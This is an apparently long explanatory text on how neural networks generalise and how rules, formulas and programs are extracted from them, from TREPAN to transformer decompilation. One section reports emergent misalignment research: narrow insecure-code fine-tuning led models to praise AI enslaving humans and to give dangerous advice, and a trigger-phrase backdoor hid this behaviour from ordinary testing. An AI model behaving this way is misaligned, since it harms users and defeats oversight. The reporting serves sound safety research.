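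Checking and retrying could also account for some of the improvement. Li and colleagues compared versions with and without decomposition on WebArena, a more realistic collection of websites, this time updating the weights by reinforcement learning based on the model's own assessments. The success rate rose from 12.1% to 21.0% with decomposition, but only to 12.5% without it. Dividing the page therefore matters, though the model still failed most of the tasks.

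A harness is the software around a model that controls what it reads and what happens to its output. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether a harness could help a model transfer what it learns. In an ordinary agent, the model rereads a growing record of everything it has done. In their Recursive Language Model, the long input stays in a file, and the model writes code to search or divide it and can send pieces to fresh copies of a language model. Each copy receives a short, familiar kind of input even when the whole task is unlike anything in training. Zhang and colleagues call this being locally in-distribution.

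Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short tasks, with and without harnesses, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often did better on the training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With a recursive harness, its performance on long tasks closely followed its performance on short ones.

For some tasks, such as following links in a large graph, the model wrote a short program that worked on inputs of any length. Other tasks required judging many pieces of text, which code alone could not do, and the model did better on these because it could call further copies of itself. A simpler harness with helper agents did worse on such tasks, partly because the model had learned habits that only work on short inputs, such as writing out long lists itself instead of using code.

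Strategies also carried over between subjects when the tasks had the same structure. After learning to find texts with a similar writing style, the system became better at finding similar maths problems. These results are for the whole system, not the network alone. The network still handles mostly short and familiar inputs, while a harness of ordinary code supplies the repetition that is hard for transformers to learn. This distinction may not matter to someone who only needs the task done, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the network has learned, because tests with and without the harness measure different things.

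### Transfer that nobody wanted

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated domains. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some, for example, praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and was about 6% on a larger set fixed in advance. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

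Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security lesson. The second control used the same flawed code, so learning to write it cannot be the whole explanation. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, since secretly giving someone dangerous code suggests bad intentions. In a further experiment, the flawed code appeared in training only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers mostly when the phrase was present, so testing without it would have missed the problem.

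*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) later found a plausible mechanism by comparing a model's representations before and after such training. It identified a feature linked to morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening this feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misaligned answers in the fine-tuned model. These interventions show that the feature influences the behaviour, though other features also contributed. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

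One remaining question is why the model does not learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful advice in a single subject, such as medicine. They could confine the harm to that subject only by adding a penalty for changes in behaviour elsewhere. The general solution, in which the harm spread to other subjects, fitted the training data equally well with a smaller change to the weights, and it was more stable. The examples were compatible with both solutions, just as Marcus's even numbers were compatible with two ways of treating the last digit. Marcus's network learned the narrower pattern and these models learned the broader one, so the training examples alone were not enough to predict how far the learned behaviour would spread.

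## Extracting rules by querying the network

Researchers can try to predict how a trained network will behave on new inputs by extracting a rule from it. They must decide how much of the network's internal workings to use and what kind of rule to look for.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the usual classification of methods. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on many inputs, record the outputs and fit a rule to the resulting pairs. Decompositional methods use the weights to translate each unit into a rule, then combine the rules. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

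Black-box extraction works on any network, but its evidence is limited to the inputs tested. Unit-by-unit extraction uses the network's actual calculations. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) describes this method as highly faithful but computationally demanding. The method also requires units simple enough to describe individually.

### Translating a single unit

Suppose a unit has three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 3. The unit switches on if the weighted sum reaches a threshold of 5. One active input gives 3, which is too low, but two give 6 and three give 9. The unit therefore switches on when at least two of its three inputs are active. This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N conditions hold.

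A plain if-then rule joins its conditions with "and", so this unit needs three of them: one for a and b, one for a and c, and one for b and c. "At least 11 of 21" is still a single M-of-N rule, but it takes 21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716 plain if-then rules. Each group of 11 inputs needs its own rule, because there is a case in which exactly those 11 are on. Someone who searched only for plain if-then rules would probably conclude that the unit has no readable description.

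No rule language can express every function concisely. Stating that an odd number of 21 inputs are on takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) plain if-then rules, and no single M-of-N rule can express it. A finite-state machine that reads the inputs in order needs only two states, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count.

M-of-N rules suit neural networks because units add up evidence, but the weights in a trained unit are rarely equal. If a and b have weights of 3 and c has a weight of 1, the same threshold gives the rule "a and b". Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, compared a unit's weights with templates, each covering the weights that correspond to one symbolic expression, and chose the best match.

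Unit-by-unit extraction had early successes. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1991) extracted rules from networks trained on molecular biology problems, and the rules were about as accurate as the networks. These networks started with experts' rules, so their units probably still had recognisable roles after training.

The translation becomes less reliable when units can take values between on and off. Suppose the three inputs with weights of 3 are 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Rounding changes the first two to 1, so according to the rule the unit should be on. But the actual weighted sum is 3.6, which is too low to turn it on.

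### Growing a tree from queries

A decision tree is a set of questions about an input, in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. Every route from the top of the tree to an output is an if-then rule. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a program that builds such a tree by querying a network, which means running the network on chosen inputs.

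TREPAN begins by running the network on its training examples and using the outputs as labels, whether or not they are correct. At this point, the tree is a single leaf that gives the same output for every input. TREPAN then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a question. It chooses the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. For example, a leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives only 10% but agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

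To choose a good question, TREPAN needs examples that reach this leaf. An ordinary tree-growing program soon runs short of them because each question divides the remaining training data. With 303 patients, a leaf below four questions receives about 19 on average. TREPAN generates more examples by drawing a random value for each feature, based on how often the values occur in the training data and consistent with the answers that lead to this leaf. It then labels these examples by running the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.

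TREPAN builds each question in its tree by finding the single condition that best separates the network's outputs, then trying to add more conditions. For example, it might change "a" to "at least one of a and b" or "both a and b", and then try M-of-N questions with three conditions. It keeps an addition only if the new question separates the outputs better. A leaf becomes final once further queries make it very likely that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it have the same output. The tree stops growing at 15 questions.

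Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the training data:

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 accuracy | Questions, TREPAN | Questions, C4.5 |
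|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The trees from the networks were more accurate than the trees from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The extra examples probably explain much of this advantage. Counting questions makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N question can list several conditions. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees had 20.8 conditions and C4.5's had 17.5. For protein coding, TREPAN's trees were still much smaller, with 36 conditions against 155 for C4.5.

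The trees described some networks better than others. For promoters, the tree's fidelity was lower than its accuracy, so the tree must have got many cases right that the network got wrong. By these figures, it corrected about 60% of the network's mistakes, so it would be a poor guide to when the network fails. TREPAN also draws the value of each feature separately, so some of its made-up patients have combinations of values that no real patient has. Part of the tree may therefore describe how the network behaves on inputs that never occur.

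### Proving that a rule holds

TREPAN uses a statistical test to decide whether a leaf is final, so rare exceptions can remain. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun (1995) developed validity interval analysis, which can prove that a rule holds for every input in its range.

The unit with three weights of 3 and a threshold of 5 also shows how such a proof works. Let its inputs take any value from 0 to 1, and consider the rule "if a and b are both at least 0.9, the unit is on". Suppose some input in this range leaves the unit off. The weighted sum for that input must be below 5. But a and b each contribute at least 2.7, so the sum is at least 5.4, whatever the value of c. This is a contradiction, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs in its range.

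Validity interval analysis tests whether a rule holds for a whole network. It assigns each unit an interval of possible values and assumes that the input lies in the rule's range but the network gives the wrong output. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming to exclude values that cannot occur together. If no values remain for some unit, the rule is true of the network. The method never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one because it handles each layer of weights separately.

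Thrun applied the method to a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. Some joint positions are unsafe because the arm would hit the table. Starting from a random position, the program widened the range of each joint angle little by little and checked each time that the rule still held. One resulting rule is that the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1% of all positions.

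Most rules covered far less. The first 10 covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough to cover half of the space, which does not fit these figures.) Each rule describes a box-shaped range, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so covering the space near it takes ever smaller boxes. The rules have perfect fidelity where they apply, but 10,000 rules are too many for a person to read, and they still leave about a sixth of the space uncovered.

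### Extracting an automaton

Trees and boxes need a fixed number of inputs, so they do not suit networks that read strings of any length. A finite automaton suits these networks better because it reads one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and each symbol moves it from its current state to the next. The final state determines whether the automaton accepts or rejects the string.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, to extract automata from recurrent networks. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if not, produces a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

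Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty string, "0" and "1", so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The equivalence query produces the counterexample 000. L* then adds 00 to both "1" and "0". The network accepts 100 but rejects 000, so "1" and "0" must lead to different states. More comparisons of this kind lead to an automaton with four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that 000 has already occurred.

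A membership query only requires running the network, but an equivalence query is harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries by looking inside the network, so their method is not purely black-box. A recurrent network stores a summary of its input so far as a vector. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of these vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, which produces a second, rougher automaton.

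They then search for a string on which the two automata disagree, and run the network on it. If the automaton from L* disagrees with the network, the string is a counterexample and L* adds states. If the rough automaton disagrees with the network, the program splits one of its regions and compares again. The search ends when the automata agree, but both may still differ from the network. In one case, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network badly.

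The language without 000 is one of seven standard test languages, and the method recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages that were more complicated. For 36 of these, the extracted automaton was identical to the one that defined the language.

The method also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no counterexample. The search succeeded because it looked for strings on which the network departs from a simple description, while the test examples came from the same source as the training data. A counterexample shows only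 that the network and the proposed automaton differ, so a person still has to know what an email address is to recognise "25.net" as a mistake.

Another network had learned to recognise strings with balanced brackets, also without errors in training. Each counterexample made the automaton track one more level of nesting, up to eight, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Even if the network had learned the rule perfectly, the extracted automaton would have been incomplete, because brackets can be nested to any depth and an automaton has a fixed number of states. The form in which an extractor expresses rules limits what it can find, as plain if-then rules did for "at least 11 of 21".

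### Finding a formula

When a network outputs a quantity, such as a force, the natural kind of rule is a formula. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. A common version starts with many simple formulas, alters and combines them at random, and keeps those that are short and accurate. It favours short formulas because a long enough formula can fit any finite set of points, including errors in the data.

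Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, measured the complexity of a formula by its operations, constants and variables. For each level of complexity, they took the formula with the smallest error. They then chose the one with the largest value of −Δlog(error)/Δ(complexity), which is the proportional drop in error for each added unit of complexity. The figures in this table are invented:

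| Complexity | Error | Drop in log error per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.01 |

The formula with a complexity of 7 is the best choice. The longest formula is only slightly more accurate and is more than twice as complex.

Cranmer and colleagues wanted to recover the laws of force in simulations of four or eight moving particles. Searching for one formula for the whole system would have been too hard, so they trained a graph network, which splits the problem into parts. For each pair of particles, the same small network computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages for each particle, and another small network turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Physics has the same structure, since forces act between pairs of particles and their sum determines each particle's acceleration.

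This division also makes the search much smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means checking up to 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately means checking at most two billion formulas.

Nothing in the training data labelled the messages as forces. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the messages bore almost no relation to the true forces, which explained at most 3.6% of the variation in them. When the researchers allowed only as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, the figure rose to between 94.7% and 100%. Symbolic regression on such messages often recovered the correct law. One result was

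(0.021 Δx · m₂ − 0.077 Δy · m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles in two directions, r is their total distance and m₂ is a mass. Since Δx/r and Δy/r only describe a direction, the message is proportional to the mass and falls with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The method did not succeed every time, and failed most often when the messages were not compact.

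They then tried a problem with no known formula. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, the task was to use nearby clumps to predict how dense the matter is around each one. The extracted formula adds up the masses of the neighbours, giving less weight to distant ones, and adjusts the sum for the clump's own mass. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

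To test transfer, they removed the densest fifth of the clumps from the training data and repeated the whole procedure. It produced a formula of the same form:

| | Error on the training data | Error on the denser clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network within the range of the training data, but much more accurate outside it. A likely reason is that networks with ReLU units extrapolate in straight lines, while the formula stays curved. The result comes from one split of one data set, so it shows that a formula can transfer better than its network, not that formulas usually do. It is also evidence that the formula describes the network poorly, since the two must have given quite different answers for the dense clumps.

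### Accurate orbits without a law of gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to extract a law of gravitation from a network whose structure was not borrowed from physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

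Johannes Kepler could predict orbits in the 17th century without knowing why the planets followed them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and also applied to other problems. The law is F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

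They trained it further to output the force on each planet. If it had already represented what determines the force, a few examples should have been enough. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to the results, with the masses and the distance as variables.

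They repeated the symbolic regression on five samples of solar systems and obtained five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they trained a separate predictor that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Symbolic regression on its outputs gave Newton's law for every sample, so the search was able to find the law.

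Symbolic regression always returns some formula, however badly it fits, so the strange formulas are not laws that the transformer learned. The stronger evidence against a single law is that the formulas changed from sample to sample. If the predicted forces had followed a single short formula, the search should have found roughly the same one each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on separate heuristics for different groups of orbits.

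The two studies differ in several ways that matter for extraction:

| | Graph network | Orbit transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Masses, positions and velocities | Sequence of positions |
| Output in training | Acceleration | Next position |
| Structure | One function for every pair, with the results added | Nothing specific to physics |
| Source of the formula | Messages inside the network | Forces predicted after further training |

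The graph network's task was much closer to the law of gravitation, because it predicted acceleration, which is force divided by mass, and it received the masses. The transformer had to infer any masses it needed from the orbits. This weakens the comparison with the predictor that received the true masses, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. A transformer could have learned the law perfectly and still be unable to calculate the force on a planet from the planet's positions. But the missing mass does not easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the transformer could calculate from its input.

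Built-in structure also helped. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who did recover the law of gravitation from orbits with a graph network. That network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to learn the force. The designers had supplied part of the rule, as with the units that square their inputs. Extraction worked best where people already knew the form of the answer and needed the network to fill in one part.

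Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place and turn over pieces. They trained networks on lists of moves until about 90% or more of the networks' preferred next moves were legal, then trained one network further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Predicting the next move requires only part of the information about the board, and the network seems to have learned little more than that. Someone trying to extract the full rules of a system may therefore be looking for something that the training task never required.

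### Deeper networks, and where these methods stop

In a deep network, unit-by-unit extraction has to join the rules for one layer to those for the next, and errors accumulate. If the rules for each of five layers introduced an error on 5% of inputs, independently and without ever cancelling out, the combined rules would agree with the network on only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of inputs. In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) searched for the best M-of-N rules at each layer of several deep networks. Generally, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Odense therefore used rules for the final layer and pictures to suggest what the units feeding into it responded to.

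A more recent approach is to train networks that are easy to translate into rules. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a layer designed so that people can read logical rules directly from its weights, and these rules match the layer's predictions. This approach does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

Recent black-box extraction often resembles TREPAN. Alsowail and colleagues trained networks on two tables of clinical data, fitted a decision tree to each network's outputs and turned the tree into rules:

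| Data | Network accuracy | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

A set of four rules whose accuracy is within two points of a network's is useful to a doctor. But the researchers selected rules for accuracy, brevity and speed, none of which measures agreement with the network. The short rule sets are therefore better evidence that simple rules can predict these diagnoses than that the networks follow those rules.

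Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combined deep learning with symbolic explanations. Only 79 extracted rules from trained networks. Most of the others built symbolic knowledge into the training or the network, and this approach grew faster after 2020. Rule sets and decision trees were still the most common forms of explanation. Few studies tested whether the explanations helped people, and measures of success varied so much that the results are hard to compare.

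The number of possible inputs limits all these methods. The promoter problem has only 57 features, but each is one of four DNA letters, so there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs. TREPAN uses perhaps 15,000 of them to choose its 15 questions. This can be enough if a few features determine most outputs, but not if the network combines many features in ways that rarely show up in random samples. A photograph has thousands of pixels and a language model's prompt can be even longer, so the number of possible inputs is far larger for those networks.

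Extraction also requires inputs that people can name. A doctor can understand a rule about blood pressure, but a rule that begins "if pixel 4,512 is brighter than 0.4" explains nothing, even if it is correct. This is because no single pixel stands for an ear or a wheel, and the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. The successful formulas also relied on named inputs, since people had supplied mass and distance as variables. When nobody knows the right variables, researchers first have to find them inside the network, which is a separate problem.

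A rule may be long even when the network has few inputs and they have clear names. After three minutes on the email network, L* had produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was still close to chance. For some networks, the automata had more than 30,000 states. Each state L* adds corresponds to a real difference in how the network treats some strings, so the length comes from the network's behaviour and a better search would not remove it. The choice is then between a short rule that is often wrong about the network and a long one that nobody can read. Thrun doubted that any method could turn every network into a compact and accurate set of rules. However, a program with loops or counting can be much shorter than the equivalent list of rules, and researchers have recovered such programs from the weights of some small transformers.

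## Recovering a program from the weights of a small network

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums and worked out the networks' method from their weights. The networks had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles.

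### Adding on a circle

If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is an angle of ω = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees, and the number a is at the angle ωa. Going 5 + 4 = 9 steps ends at the same point as going 2 steps, so adding angles gives the remainder after division by 7.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes, the attention and MLP layers combine these coordinates through two standard identities:

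cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) · cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) · sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) · cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) · sin(ωb)

The output layer then uses a similar identity to give each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). The correct answer gets the highest score, 1, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 7, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

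The network repeats this calculation at several frequencies. At frequency k, each step around the circle is k times as large, so the numbers appear in a different order. The final score is the sum of the cosines. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, three frequencies give these scores:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
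| **2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.62. With a modulus of 113, as in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the neighbours would score 0.998, leaving a much smaller margin. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores well at one scores badly at another.

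Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and by removing particular frequencies from the network's internal calculations. The rule covers every possible sum, but a modulus of 113 allows only 12,769 of them. Each new sum combines numbers the network has already seen, so solving it is not evidence that the network can handle larger numbers.

The same networks show grokking, meaning that they fit their training examples long before they do well on new ones. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to track how it developed during training. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the circuit that adds angles, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only in the last phase, because until then the memorised answers interfered with the general method. The weights can therefore contain a general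 rule even when the test score is poor.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks solve the task by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 5 and 4 lies on a particular line through the centre, as do the midpoints between 6 and 3, 2 and 0, and any other two numbers whose sum is 2 modulo 7. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying the line.

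The two methods can give the same answers with different confidence. The midpoint between 5 and 4 is at 90% of the circle's radius from the centre, while the midpoint between 6 and 3 is at only 22%, so averaging gives a weaker signal for 6 + 3. If a network adds angles, the signal is equally strong for both sums because its strength depends only on the total.

Trigonometric solutions also appear in networks that output images rather than numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) represented numbers as images and found such a solution in a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise step by step. In each of these studies, people had to recognise the trigonometry themselves. Huang and colleagues' decompilation method (2026) automates much of the search for a program, without assuming which algorithm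 the network uses.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The method first translates the transformer into D-RASP, a version of RASP that matches a transformer's calculations exactly. Every program starts with two variables. One, called token, holds the symbol at each position, and the other, pos, holds the position itself. Four operations build further variables and the output:

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
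|---|---|---|
| Select | Scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one | Attention |
| Aggregate | Turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages a variable with them | Attention |
| Element-wise operation | Applies a function at each position separately | MLP |
| Project | Turns a variable into scores for the next symbol | Output layer |

A transformer adds all its results into the residual stream, whereas the program keeps them in separate variables. If an attention head collects information about both symbols and positions, for example, the program has one variable with an entry for each symbol and another with an entry for each position. The variables have this form regardless of the directions in which the network stores the information, so superposition does not make them unreadable.

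Layer normalisation interferes with this separation. Before each attention or MLP operation, a transformer subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Normalising a sum of vectors therefore gives a different result from normalising each vector and then adding them. For example, (1, −1) and (3, −3) both become (1, −1), and these add up to (2, −2). But the sum of the original vectors, (4, −4), also becomes (1, −1).

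The linear layer-norm assumption says that the network would behave almost identically if it multiplied by a constant γ′ instead of dividing by the standard deviation:

(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β ⇒ (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here x̄ is the average of the entries, σ² is their variance, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned in training. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact when the assumption holds exactly. In practice, they train the constants to change the outputs as little as possible, then check how often the predictions still match.

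The exact program is usually far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. In a layer with four heads, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The MLP then doubles that number when it is split into functions of one variable each. A program that starts with two variables has 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four.

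The number of select operations grows even faster, because each head compares every variable with every other. In the fourth layer, this takes 4 × (2,000² + 2,000) = 16,008,000 lines. The complete program for a four-layer network with four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network.

The next step removes the parts that have little effect on the output. Each connection has a gate, and closing it replaces the information passing through with a constant. Training rewards closed gates but penalises any change in the network's outputs. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes large groups of them, then divides the remaining groups and prunes again.

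On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning cut both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program to the same three lines. The first line averages the token variable over the string, which gives each character's share. For "banana", a has a share of 3/6, n has 2/6 and b has 1/6. The second turns the shares into scores, and the third selects the character with the highest score as the prediction.

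Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named operations from a library. One selects the previous position, and another selects positions where a variable matches the current symbol. A program for copying strings without repeated symbols consists entirely of such operations. It follows the procedure that Zhou and colleagues had proposed, which finds the most recently written symbol in the original string and outputs the symbol that follows it there.

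Named operations replaced only 34% of the select operations in the published programs, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP functions. Extracting a short program is largely automatic, but researchers still have to interpret the remaining operations and functions from tables of numbers or from sample inputs and outputs.

### A program for matching brackets

One of the shortest programs comes from a network trained on correctly nested brackets, with at most four open at once. At each point, the network has to list every symbol that may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The program has four lines:

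1. Average the token variable over everything so far, including a marker at the start of the string.
2. Apply a function to the three resulting shares.
3. Use the results as scores for the three possible next symbols.
4. Allow each symbol with a positive score.

The function in the second line allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string if the two shares are equal. These cases show how it works:

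| String so far | Marker | Opening | Closing | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | Opening, end |
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Opening, end |
| ( | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | Opening, closing |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Closing |

Averaging gives shares, but the limit of four open brackets is a count. The marker makes it possible to compare the two because it occurs exactly once, so its share always corresponds to one symbol. In the last row, the difference between the shares is 4/5, which is four times the marker's share, so the program allows no further opening bracket. The rule does not depend on the length of the string, which explains how a network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols could handle strings three times as long.

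The extracted program agreed with the network on 99% of test strings. However, the function in the second line was not replaced by a named operation. Huang and colleagues inferred the function's three conditions from sample inputs, so the readable rule goes slightly beyond what the automatic method produced.

### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs. This is a strict measure of fidelity, because a match requires the same prediction at every position on which the network was trained. One different symbol in a long answer counts as a mismatch.

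For each task, they kept the network that generalised best to longer inputs:

| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs? | Networks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, tasks that also lack simple programs in theory. These results are good evidence that some networks generalise because they contain short programs, not just that short programs exist for those tasks.

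Failures to decompile a network are harder to interpret. A network that breaks down on long inputs may behave erratically there, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce that. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled and three still could not, so erratic behaviour on long inputs explains some of the failures to decompile but not all. The three recovered programs also cannot be used to explain the networks' errors on long inputs, because they no longer match the networks there.

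Failure to decompile a network is weak evidence that it has no simple algorithm. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures more to the networks than to the method, because a network that relies on heuristics may have no short program to find. But five networks that generalised to longer strings also could not be decompiled. One of them had learned nested brackets with at most three open at once and was 100% accurate at every tested length. The method worked for limits of two, four and twelve, so a limit of three should not require a fundamentally different program. The linear layer-norm assumption failed for this network.

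Another of the five networks had to check whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that this task has no program in C-RASP, the language in their theorem about length generalisation. The network was still 100% accurate on strings up to length 150. The decompilation study suggests that its random test strings may have included too few difficult cases, so the network may have learned only a good heuristic.

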